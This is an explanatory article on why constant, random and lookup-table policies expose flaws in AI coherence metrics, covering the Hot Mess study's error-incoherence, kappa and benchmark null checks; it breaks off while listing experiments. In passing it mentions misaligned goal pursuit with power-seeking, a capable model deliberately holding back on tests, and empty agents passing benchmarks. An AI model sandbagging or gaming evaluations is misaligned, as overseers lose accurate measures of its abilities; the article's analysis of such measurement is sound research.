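# Constant and random policies as counterexamples to coherence metrics

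## What coherence metrics claim to measure, and what a degenerate policy is

A coherence metric is any score that rises as a system's outputs agree with one another, or with a set of consistency rules such as the laws of probability. Researchers compute such scores for language models and other AI systems, and readers often take a high score as evidence of stable goals, real preferences or agency. The simplest reason to doubt this inference is a program that answers "A" to every question. It never contradicts itself between runs, but it has no knowledge or preferences. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that one recent metric counts both a rock and a broken model that gives one answer to everything as extremely coherent.

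A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it outputs or does. "Always answer A" is a policy, and so is a large language model's mapping from prompts to outputs. A degenerate policy scores well on some coherence metric without having the property the metric should detect. A null policy is a degenerate policy that a tester deliberately runs through a metric to see what score a system can get without that property. A policy that scores well on one metric may score badly on another, so a tester needs several null policies.

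| Null policy | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Gives the same output whatever the input | Says "yes" to every question, or reports a probability of 50 per cent for every event |
| Uniform random | Picks each available option with equal probability whatever the input | Rolls a fair die for every question |
| Position-biased | Picks an option by its place in the list | Always takes the first option |
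| Lookup table | Gives each question an arbitrary answer and never changes it | Holds "C" for one question and "A" for the next, for no reason |

On a test with lettered options, a policy that always answers "A" is both constant and position-biased. The two kinds of policy differ when the tester shuffles the options, because a program that always says "yes" still says "yes", while one that takes the first option picks whatever is now listed first. The lookup table is in some ways the most troublesome of the four, because its answers vary with the question, so it passes a check that only tests whether the system responds to its input.

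### Four things that go by the name of coherence

Much of the disagreement about these scores comes from the word "coherence". Most literally, it means getting the same result on repeated runs, which a tester checks by giving the system one task many times and measuring how much the outcomes differ. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure a related quantity, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs rather than bias. They infer that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. Replying under the LessWrong post, a co-author conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

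Coherence can also mean that one transcript, the record of a single run, contains no contradictions. Readers may infer from a consistent transcript that a single belief or plan produced all of it. This matters to anyone who supervises an AI system by reading what it writes, because a stated plan is worth monitoring only if the later steps follow from it.

A stronger sense of coherence is the pursuit of one objective over time. The classic alignment worry is that a system will very competently pursue the wrong goal, perhaps seizing power along the way. Hägele and colleagues point out that this scenario assumes the system remains a coherent optimiser over a long horizon, so evidence of this kind of coherence strengthens the worry and evidence against it tends to be reassuring. Within this sense, a commenter on the LessWrong post separated how well a single goal explains a system's behaviour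 from how much the system's parts undo one another's work. A single goal explains a thermostat's behaviour much better than that of an agent with many convoluted values, even though the agent's parts may work together smoothly.

Decision theorists mean something more formal, obedience to axioms. For probabilities, the usual requirement is that nobody can build a Dutch book against the system, a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens. For preferences, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on four axioms about lotteries, that is, gambles over outcomes:

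- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains why alignment researchers care about the four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The reasoning is that a model that passes tests of the axioms has a utility function, which researchers can try to measure and decide whether they like.

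A system can easily be coherent in one of these senses and not in another. In the same LessWrong discussion, David Johnston, who defended the Hot Mess study against some of the criticism, described a system that draws an objective at random at the start of each run and then pursues it. Such a system would score badly on consistency across runs, though each transcript alone could look single-minded. A lookup table repeats itself perfectly but has no objective. Johnston doubted that the random-objective system could last, since a system that loses track of what it was doing yesterday is liable to draw a different objective today. His argument supports some link between the senses in very capable systems, but it does not justify inferring one from another in a system whose abilities nobody has checked.

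### Reliability and validity

Psychologists distinguish reliability from validity, two properties that the word "coherence" conflates. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a chapter of a university textbook, defines reliability as the consistency of a measure and validity as the extent to which its scores represent the variable they are supposed to represent.

A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kg always shows 70, whether a child, a wardrobe or nothing is on it. Its readings are perfectly repeatable but carry no information about weight, even when someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it. In this analogy, the scale is the system under test and its readings are the system's answers. A coherence metric can show that the answers repeat, but whether they express anything is a question of validity.

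The stuck scale is a better model of a constant policy than the usual textbook examples, because its reading doesn't depend on anything. In Navarro and Foxcroft's example, a person weighs themselves while holding a sack of potatoes and gets the same wrong number every time. In the textbook chapter's example, someone measures self-esteem by holding a ruler to people's index fingers. That scale still responds to the combined weight of the person and the potatoes, and the ruler still measures finger length.

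Psychologists often assess reliability by measuring a group of people twice and correlating the two sets of scores, and they treat a correlation of 0.80 or more as good. A stuck scale that reads 70 for everyone cannot pass this test, because its scores have no variance and the correlation is undefined (the formula divides zero by zero). An AI metric that only counts matching answers would give the same scale a perfect score. However, a lookup table that assigns each person an arbitrary number and never changes it would pass the psychologists' test with a correlation of exactly 1.

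The usual rule is that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Current concepts in validity and reliability for psychometric instruments*, a review for medical researchers, states this rule for test scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, applies it to AI benchmarks, which can give exactly the same score each time and still miss much of what they are meant to measure.

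The claim that consistency is necessary needs qualification. A measure of mood should change from week to week because mood does. Likewise, a system can have a definite goal that calls for varied behaviour. One commenter on LessWrong observed that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a metric that penalises variation between runs would mark down an excellent player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock would score as coherent but lose. Tests of probabilities can mislead in a similar way. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger language models are not always more consistent than smaller ones, and warns against concluding from this that larger models reason worse overall.

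### What one counterexample proves

A single constant policy that earns a top coherence score without having stable goals refutes the claim that a top score guarantees stable goals, because that claim covers every system that could earn the score. The example leaves open the weaker claim that, among competent systems, a higher score makes stable goals more likely.

Bayes' rule shows how the two claims relate. Write G for "the system has the property" and S for "the system gets a high score". Then

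$$\frac{P(G\mid S)}{P(\text{not }G\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid G)}{P(S\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}.$$

The middle fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Null policies score high despite lacking the property, so they raise the fraction's denominator, and they raise it more the more common they are among the systems under test. If half of the systems without goals behave like constant policies, the denominator is at least 0.5, and a high score can at most double the odds that a system has goals. If only one in a hundred does, a high score can multiply those odds by at most 100.

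Johnston grants that objects with minimal capability, such as a rock, may well score as highly coherent, but argues that this is not a strong criticism of the Hot Mess study because the question of interest is what happens to coherence at high capability. That seems right as a defence of the metric's usefulness, but it requires the reader to know already that the system is competent, which the coherence score cannot show.

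There is decent evidence that coherence metrics are useful among competent systems, at least for predicting correct answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four language models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Depending on the model, agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they followed at most two distinct sequences of actions across the ten runs, but 41–65% of the time where they followed four or more. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When a model's written reasoning is cut off partway and the model finishes it again, it returns to its original answer more often if that answer was correct.

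Question difficulty explains part of Mehta's gap, since easy questions produce both agreement and right answers. Controlling for difficulty left the association significant for three of the four models, but it disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already consistent and correct on most questions. On 5.5–10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistently wrong, and these cases made up 61% of Claude's errors. On those questions, a capable model responded roughly as a lookup table with a wrong entry would. Mehta could easily check the score against correctness because the questions had an answer key, but nobody has an answer key for goals.

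### The order of work

Judging a particular metric goes best in a fixed order, starting with naming the claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, treating the task and metric in each as stand-ins for some phenomenon that support a claim about it. About 78% of the benchmarks defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The paper's first recommendation is a precise, operational definition with a stated scope. For a coherence metric, this means saying which of the four senses is at issue and what the reader may infer. The data can settle a modest claim such as "This model repeats its answer in 95% of reruns", but "This model has stable preferences" needs much more evidence.

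The next step is to compute the null agent's scores. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls this the Degenerate-Agent Check and accepts a headline metric *f* only if *f*(null agent) + ε ≤ *f*(reference agent) for some positive margin ε. The rule came out of the project's evaluation of an AI agent that moves database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, in which an empty migration beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to then. One of the metrics, in effect a coherence metric, rewarded similarity in behaviour. Two empty outputs have a similarity of 1, and Oracle itself produced no output on 11 of the first 20 test units, so an empty migration scored well on this metric.

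Other benchmarks have had the same problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and outscored an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were impossible by design, and an agent passed them by leaving the database unchanged. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, ran a script that presses random valid keys. It then tightened two of its measures, dropped one and replaced another, because random responding had passed all four too easily. By contrast, an agent that only gives one fixed reply passes none of the 397 tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use.

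A metric that survives this still leaves open which goals explain the behaviour, because consistency rarely rules out many of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends axiom tests for language models but warns that the beliefs and utilities behind a perfect pass "could be arbitrary". *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that, on a standard definition of rational response, a constant utility function makes every variable in a model an agent. It helps to write down the rival goals that fit the data equally well, including silly ones such as "output the letter A".

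Goal-directedness and capability are worth measuring only then, and they should be measured separately. Goal-directedness is the degree to which reaching a goal explains a system's behaviour or takes up its effort. Capability is what the system can do when it fully applies itself. The LessWrong critique similarly distinguishes consistent errors that come from lack of ability from those that come from lack of propensity. A system that answers "A" to everything may be a broken program or a strong model that is holding back. Its coherence score and test accuracy are the same either way. To tell the two apart, a tester has to find conditions under which the strong model would behave differently.

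## Scoring constant and random policies on repeated and reworded questions

The most common coherence metrics need no answer key, unlike the error-incoherence metric in the Hot Mess study. A tester asks a question several times, or in several wordings, and counts how often the answers match. This makes the metrics easy to run and the scores of constant and random policies easy to calculate by hand. Unless noted, the calculations below assume questions with four options.

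### The most frequent answer

Ask question *q* a total of *N* times and let *n*(*y*) be the number of runs that give answer *y*. The modal-answer share is

$$M_q=\frac{\max_y n(y)}{N},$$

and the metric averages it over questions. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, use it over 11 runs to study how reliably the OLMo 2 language models reproduce facts. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) puts reworded prompts in place of reruns, so that *N* counts wordings.

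A constant policy scores 1. A uniform random policy averages 0.63 over two runs, 0.50 over five and 0.41 over eleven. These averages exceed 0.25 because some answer always comes up most often by luck, and they approach 0.25 only as the number of runs grows. Raw scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

These null scores provide baselines for interpreting reported results. On one set of questions about events after its training, the smallest OLMo 2 model had a modal-answer share of 74% and an accuracy of 34%. The accuracy is low partly because Ye and colleagues kept only questions that the models had failed in open-ended form. A policy that chooses uniformly at random among four options would have a modal-answer share of 41%, so the model scored only 33 points above that baseline. Ye and colleagues define their measure as agreement regardless of correctness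 and rightly read it alongside accuracy.

The same arithmetic affects a measure of confident error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, subtract accuracy from the modal-answer share over five runs and interpret the gap as the degree to which a model is confidently wrong. On an emoji-prediction task, the gap is +0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and +0.39 for GPT-4o. But a uniform random policy, which has no confidence in any answer, has a gap of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 with four options and still +0.24 with twenty. Both models exceed that, so they do repeat wrong answers, but a constant policy scores higher still, at +0.75 with four options. Zhang and colleagues go on to posit a stable internal "attractor" behind the repetition, and eventually values, which is a large inference from a number that a constant policy maximises.

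### Pairs of answers

The other common count takes pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing and finds the share that get the same answer. With *P* the set of pairs and *a*(*p*) the answer to prompt *p*,

$$A=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,p')\in P}\mathbf{1}[a(p)=a(p')],$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the answers match and zero otherwise. The constant policy again scores 1. The uniform random policy agrees with itself on 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 of pairs, however many the tester collects, so this metric at least has a null score that stays put.

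*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) uses this share as one of five measures of whether an AI agent keeps a stable identity. A program that prints "I am a travel-planning assistant" whatever input it receives would get a perfect score on four of them, provided its prompt assigns it that role. These are identifiability (whether its self-description matches the expected one), consistency across paraphrases, persistence across sessions, and recovery after an attempt to disrupt its identity. It scores zero only on continuity, which tests whether it can recall a fact from earlier in the session. Because the program's output never changes, the persistence and recovery formulas would give 0/0, but both add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which turns an undefined result into a perfect score.

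*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applies the pair count to language models that judge other models' output. It tests 25 such judges on 880 items, each presented under two instructions that differ only in wording. A judge that gives the same wrong answers under both instructions scores 1.0 by design, because the paper treats accuracy as a separate question.

They also had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because the better candidate came first in every item that compared two. A null policy that always answered "A" was therefore indistinguishable from a perfect judge, and most judges got a perfect stability score. The new version shows each pair in both orders, which lowers the always-"A" judge's accuracy to 50%. Its stability score, which measures agreement across wordings, is still 1 because the rewording doesn't change the order of the candidates.

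A similar thing happens when judges rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The real judges agreed with themselves across wordings on 56–89% of items. A judge that always answers "4" would rank first with 100%, but it would be right only 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the most accurate of the 25 real judges.

### Distributions instead of answers

A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each option can compare those instead of sampled answers. If *p* and *q* are the distributions under two wordings, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each lies from their average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

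$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no option in common. A low value is good if the aim is robustness to wording.

The constant policy scores 0, and so does the uniform random policy, because its distribution is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) under any wording. The random policy had the worst score on sampled pairs, but here it ties for the best. The metric therefore penalises randomness only when the tester compares sampled answers instead of distributions.

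| Policy | Most frequent answer, 5 runs of one prompt | Agreement across two wordings | Divergence across two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First-listed option, order unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lookup table keyed to the question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lookup table keyed to the exact text | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 bits |
| Uniform random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The score also depends on the number of samples. If a tester estimates each distribution from a single answer, each estimate puts all the probability on one option, so the divergence is 0 if the answers match and 1 bit if they don't. The average divergence is then 1 − *A*, and the die again ranks last, with 0.75 bits. As the number of samples grows, the die's score improves toward the perfect score it gets with exact probabilities.

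Whether to compare single answers or distributions depends on the claim. Someone who will act on a single verdict cares whether a second one would match. Someone who wants to know whether wording influences the model should compare distributions, which can change even when the answers don't. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a physics problem four times, changing only the floor area of the laboratory, which doesn't affect the answer. The model was right every time, so any count of matching answers would be perfect, but the probability it assigned to the right answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 between the first version and the last. Across 140 such families of problems, half showed a drop by a factor of about 1.65 or more.

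Mishra and colleagues observe that an ideal solver would have a drop of zero. A policy that gives every possible answer equal probability would also have a drop of zero, because the score compares prompts only within a family, and all prompts in a family have the same right answer.

In other work, low divergence is not clearly good. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares answers with and without a persona in the prompt, and answers for travellers at a regional airport with those for travellers at a hub. Real travellers' preferences may well differ between the two airports, but a policy that ignores the prompt would show no difference.

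### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the standard attempt to discount agreement that would arise anyway. If two runs agree on a share *p*ₒ of items, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each drew its answers independently at its own overall frequencies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose a system answers yes/no questions at random, saying "yes" 95% of the time. Two independent runs agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, which would look good in a table. The agreement expected by chance is also 90.5%, so kappa is 0, as it should be. A uniform random policy with four options also gets a kappa of 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 25%.

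If the system answers "yes" every time, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0. Kappa is therefore undefined for the policy that is most important to detect. Code that drops undefined values omits the policy from the results without penalizing it, and code that replaces them with 1, because agreement was perfect, ranks it first.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that handles any number of raters and missing ratings, is also undefined when the data contain only one answer. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and both disagreements are then zero. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, argued that data without variation cannot demonstrate reliability, however complete the agreement, because raters who never use a second category have not shown that they can tell cases apart. It makes sense to read kappa's 0/0 the same way. The undefined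 value should appear in the results as "not shown", next to the share of items that got the most common answer.

Kappa also draws the opposite complaint, that it understates real agreement when one answer is common. Take 100 items on which two runs disagree 10 times, five in each direction. If the 90 agreements split into 45 "yes" and 45 "no", expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If they split into 85 "yes" and 5 "no", expected agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44, although the runs still disagree only 10 times. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as a paradox of high agreement and low kappa.

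The objection to kappa is strongest when most items have the same correct answer. A competent judge shown 90 true statements and 10 false ones should say "yes" about 90 times, and kappa counts part of the resulting agreement as chance. The objection is a weaker reason to return to raw agreement, which doesn't distinguish this judge from the biased coin. The better fix is to balance the items so that neither answer is correct more often. Bellibatlu and colleagues report kappa beside every raw agreement figure, which at least lets readers see both problems.

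The lookup table gets a kappa of 1, even though kappa corrects for chance, and it also gets a perfect correlation on the psychologists' test.

### Noise floors

A reworded prompt can get a different answer because the wording mattered or because the system is random. Rerunning the unchanged prompt shows how often randomness alone changes the answer. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for AI agents that work from a library of written instructions, called skills. When the skills were reworded without changing their meaning, 77.5–87.0% of tasks kept the same outcome (success or failure), depending on the method and environment. Two runs with the original skills agreed on 91.9–94.4% of tasks, so randomness explains some of the changed outcomes but not most of them.

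An agent that fails every task would pass this check, because its outcomes never change and both figures are therefore 100%. It would also pass the study's test with corrupted skills, which requires only that the agent do no worse than it does with no skills. But Feng and colleagues first require that the original skills raise the success rate above the rate without them. This excludes any agent that ignores its skills, however well it performs, because it gains nothing from them. An agent that succeeds at random also gains nothing on average, but a lucky run could give it a small gain, which the protocol accepts with a warning.

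Bellibatlu and colleagues go a step further and subtract the floor. They judge each item twice under each wording and take the agreement across wordings minus the agreement on identical prompts. The result looks like a corrected agreement score, but the algebra shows that it has become something else. With *p* and *q* again the answer distributions under the two wordings, and the repeat agreement averaged over both, the expected difference is

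$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Big)=-\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2.$$

The right-hand side is a distance between two distributions, so subtracting the floor turns a metric that penalises randomness into one that doesn't. The constant policy scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the uniform random policy scores ¼ − ¼ = 0, which is the best possible expected score.

This happens with real judges. One DeepSeek judge scored −0.002 on rating coherence, the closest to zero of any judge on that task, where the typical loss was around −0.18. It also gave inconsistent answers on 37% of identical prompts, which left little agreement for rewording to reduce. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.206 on the task through a direct connection and −0.124 inside agent software that made its answers noisier. Its corrected score improved even though its agreement across wordings fell from 0.79 to 0.56.

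Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result whose agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90. Eleven of 98 results fall below this threshold. They chose it after a pilot in which a wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hidden the whole effect of wording, and they report that their pooled conclusions hold whether or not they apply it. The threshold excludes the uniform random policy, whose repeat agreement is 0.25, but the constant policy passes with a repeat agreement of 1 and a perfect corrected score of 0.

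### Leaving out scores that never vary

When the outputs are grades rather than categories, a tester can correlate two sets of grades and give no score if either set is constant. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) has language models grade one another's analogies from 1 to 10 against a reference entry whose grade is fixed in advance. To test whether a judge applies a consistent standard, Nordfors sets the reference grade to 5, 6, 7 and 8 in turn and correlates the judge's grades between runs, counting only pairs of runs in which both sets of grades vary. A judge that gives everything a 7 therefore gets no score. GPT-4o-mini's grades for factual accuracy hardly varied, and its entry in the table is "n/a".

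The rule catches only policies that give every entry the same grade. A judge that always gives 8 to the same arbitrarily chosen entry and 7 to the rest has a correlation of 1 between every pair of runs. A judge whose grades vary in only two of the four runs is scored on one pair of runs instead of six. Publishing the spread of the grades and the number of pairs behind each average would expose both cases.

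### Pairing an edit that should not matter with one that should

Every remedy so far applies to answers to questions that should have the same answer. These remedies don't penalize the constant policy, because keeping the same answer is correct for such questions. The constant policy loses points only when some of the edits should change the answer.

Mishra and colleagues distinguish invariance tests, whose edits should not change the answer, from contrast sets, whose small edits typically do. In one of their problems, an object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s on a laboratory floor of 10 m², and the task is to find its kinetic energy, which is 36 joules. Changing the floor area to 80 m² should make no difference, but changing the mass to 4 kg should double the answer to 72 joules. A program that always prints "36 J" passes the invariance test and fails the contrast test.

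A metric has to score the reworded and edited versions of a question together. The null scores below are for questions with four answer options. Each question has an original version, a reworded version and an edited version with a different right answer.

| Policy | Same answer after rewording | Different answer after the edit | Both | All three answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
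| Uniform random | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/64 |
| Lookup table keyed to the question | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/16 |

Averaging the two halves of the test gives the constant policy and the uniform random policy 0.5 each. Requiring the same item to pass both halves lowers their scores to 0 and 0.19. The lookup table still gets 0.75, since its arbitrary answer to the edited question usually differs from its arbitrary answer to the original. Its score falls only if the metric requires the correct answer to the edited question, which needs an answer key or at least a rule for how the answer should change.

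The swapped candidates in *JudgeSense* already provide such a rule. If a judge picks A and the tester swaps the candidates, the judge should then pick B, so a judge that always says "A" breaks the rule.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated forecasts and asked each to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that match when a model gets the same prompt ten times. Calibration is the share of cases in which a higher number got a phrase further up the scale, multiplied by a penalty for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency on both tasks. Its calibration was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where it used a few moderate phrases whatever the numbers.

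The constant policy cannot do well on calibration. It uses only one phrase, so there are no cases to compare, and one of the paper's two penalties multiplies by log 1, which is zero. The uniform random policy does surprisingly well. It orders cases correctly half the time and uses every phrase, so by the paper's formula it averages 0.5 on uncertainty, while none of the nine models scored above 0.40. Ranking the forecasts by their variance raises GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still not far above the random policy's. The penalty added to lower the scores of constant policies therefore rewards random ones for using many phrases. Raising the models' sampling temperature, which makes their choices more random, also tended to raise calibration slightly and lower consistency.

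The random policy scores low on consistency because it gives the same answer on only one pair in seven. No policy that ignores its input can match both of GPT-5.4's scores for likelihood, 1.0 and 0.96, but a few lines of code that average the forecast and look up the phrase could. Passing both halves of the test is therefore evidence that a system uses its input, but not that it wants anything.

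## The share of error due to variance: the 2026 Hot Mess study and its critics

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the model fails by accident and not by pursuing a wrong goal. They expect accidents to dominate as AI systems take on longer tasks. But a program that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance, so it scores 0, which is perfect coherence by this measure, even though the program pursues no goal.

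### The 2023 survey

The hypothesis that greater intelligence may bring less coherence is older than the metric. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the Hot Mess study, questioned whether a superintelligent machine would pursue a single goal more consistently than any human or institution does, as the usual argument about AI risk assumes. He pointed out that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans.

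To test whether more intelligent entities are less coherent, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. In every category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second.

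The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. This may be because a single ranking had to cover how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A simple organism does well on the first of these because it does so little. Sohl-Dickstein raised a version of this worry, that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but people understand fewer of the things crows do. A commenter pointed out a further problem with the list of organisations. Organisations usually become well known by being clever or well run, so a list of famous ones leaves out most of those that are neither, which alone can make the two qualities look opposed.

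Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and asked for objective measures to replace the rankings, such as how much a model's performance changes with small changes in the task or the random seed. A footnote had already put the hypothesis in statistical terms. The usual story is that a superintelligent AI that fails will fail through bias, by reliably doing the wrong thing, whereas the hot mess theory predicts that it will fail through variance.

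### From errors to a ratio

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. They add up to the total error:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}.$$

In textbooks, variance usually comes from retraining the model on different data. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and run it repeatedly on the same question, so their variance comes from random sampling and, in some tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt.

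For multiple-choice questions, the version of the formula that is easiest to work by hand uses the Brier score, a squared distance between probabilities. Let *y* be a list with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Let *f* be the probabilities that the model gives in one run; if it only gives a letter, that letter gets a 1. With *f̂* the average of *f* over runs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert y-\hat f\rVert^2}_{\text{Bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\hat f\rVert^2}_{\text{Variance}}.$$

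Error-incoherence adds up the variance over all questions *q* and divides by the summed error:

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_q \text{Variance}(q)}{\sum_q \text{Error}(q)}.$$

It runs from 0, where every error is the same in each run, to 1, where the errors cancel out in the average.

A special case shows what the ratio responds to. Suppose a model answers a question with a letter, is right with probability *p*, and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. Its error is 2(1 − *p*) and its variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence on that question is just *p*. The more often it is right, the more incoherent its errors. Over many such questions the score becomes

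$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

If we pick one of the model's failures at random and run that question again, the ratio is the chance that the rerun succeeds. When the wrong answers also differ from one another, the score rises above *p*, but with four options it cannot exceed (1 + 2*p*)/3 on any one question.

The score mostly reflects how errors are distributed over the questions. A model that is always right on nine questions in ten and always gives the same wrong answer on the tenth scores 0. A model that is right nine times out of ten on every question has the same 90% accuracy but scores at least 0.9.

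### Null scores

The table gives the exact Brier scores of some simple policies on four-option questions. Accuracy is the average probability a policy gives the right answer, and the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

| Policy | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "A", or an arbitrary lookup table | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
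| Picks one option uniformly at random | 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Reports 25% for each option every time | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 99% of the time, with random slips | 99% | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.99 |
| Always right | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

Three policies that know nothing, or worse than nothing, get the most coherent score available. The model that is nearly always right gets the least coherent one. The uniform random policy comes out at 0.5 however many options there are, because its squared bias and its variance are always equal. (With 30 runs per question, the estimate averages 0.48, since the runs lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one.)

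A policy that assigns 25% to every option has the same accuracy and the same average answer as the die. Only the form of the output differs, but the score falls from 0.5 to 0. A comparison between a model that gives letters and one that gives probabilities is therefore likely to show a difference of this kind because of the output format alone.

### What the logarithmic version changes

The paper's main multiple-choice results measure error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Bias and variance are then both Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ, and the average answer is a geometric mean.

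When a model answers with only a letter, a wrong answer gives the right option a probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescaling. The loss for a wrong letter is then about 27.6, compared with 1.39 for assigning 25% to each of four options.

The constant policies still score 0, but the uniform random policy's error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.93. The random policy is wrong three times in four, for an average error of ¾ × 27.6 = 20.7. Its geometric mean gives each option 25%, so the bias term is only 1.39 and the remaining 19.3 is variance. With 30 runs per question, the estimated score is lower, at about 0.86, because one letter usually comes up more than the others by chance and the geometric mean exaggerates its lead. The score also depends on the added constant. With 10⁻⁶ in place of 10⁻¹², the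 exact score would be 0.87.

The geometric mean also behaves much like a majority vote. If the right letter is clearly the most common, nearly all of the error counts as variance, whether the model is right 60% of the time or 99%. If the same wrong letter comes up 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the share of error due to variance is about 0.67 in the KL version and 0.4 in the Brier version.

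Hägele and colleagues report that the different versions show qualitatively similar trends. This supports comparing the direction of trends within an experiment, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the failures are accidents, since the same coin-flipping program can score 0.5 or 0.93. The smoothing matters most for models that answer with letters. The main results for the frontier models come from a prompt that asked for a probability on each option.

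Two scoring rules in the appendix create further null policies. The paper counted any answer the scorer could not parse as equal odds on every option, so a model that printed only gibberish would score 0. In the coding tests, a run that reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour counted as having changed none of the tests. An agent that sat idle until the limit would get the same result in every run and also score 0.

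### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues ran the work in summer 2025 on models that were then at the frontier: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 samples per question. Their tests were:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each question ran with ten different sets of worked examples and three samples for each.
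- SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software. The target is for every unit test to pass, and the error is the share that fail.
- Model-written safety questions, about matters such as being switched off. The target is the answer that the dataset labels as aligned.
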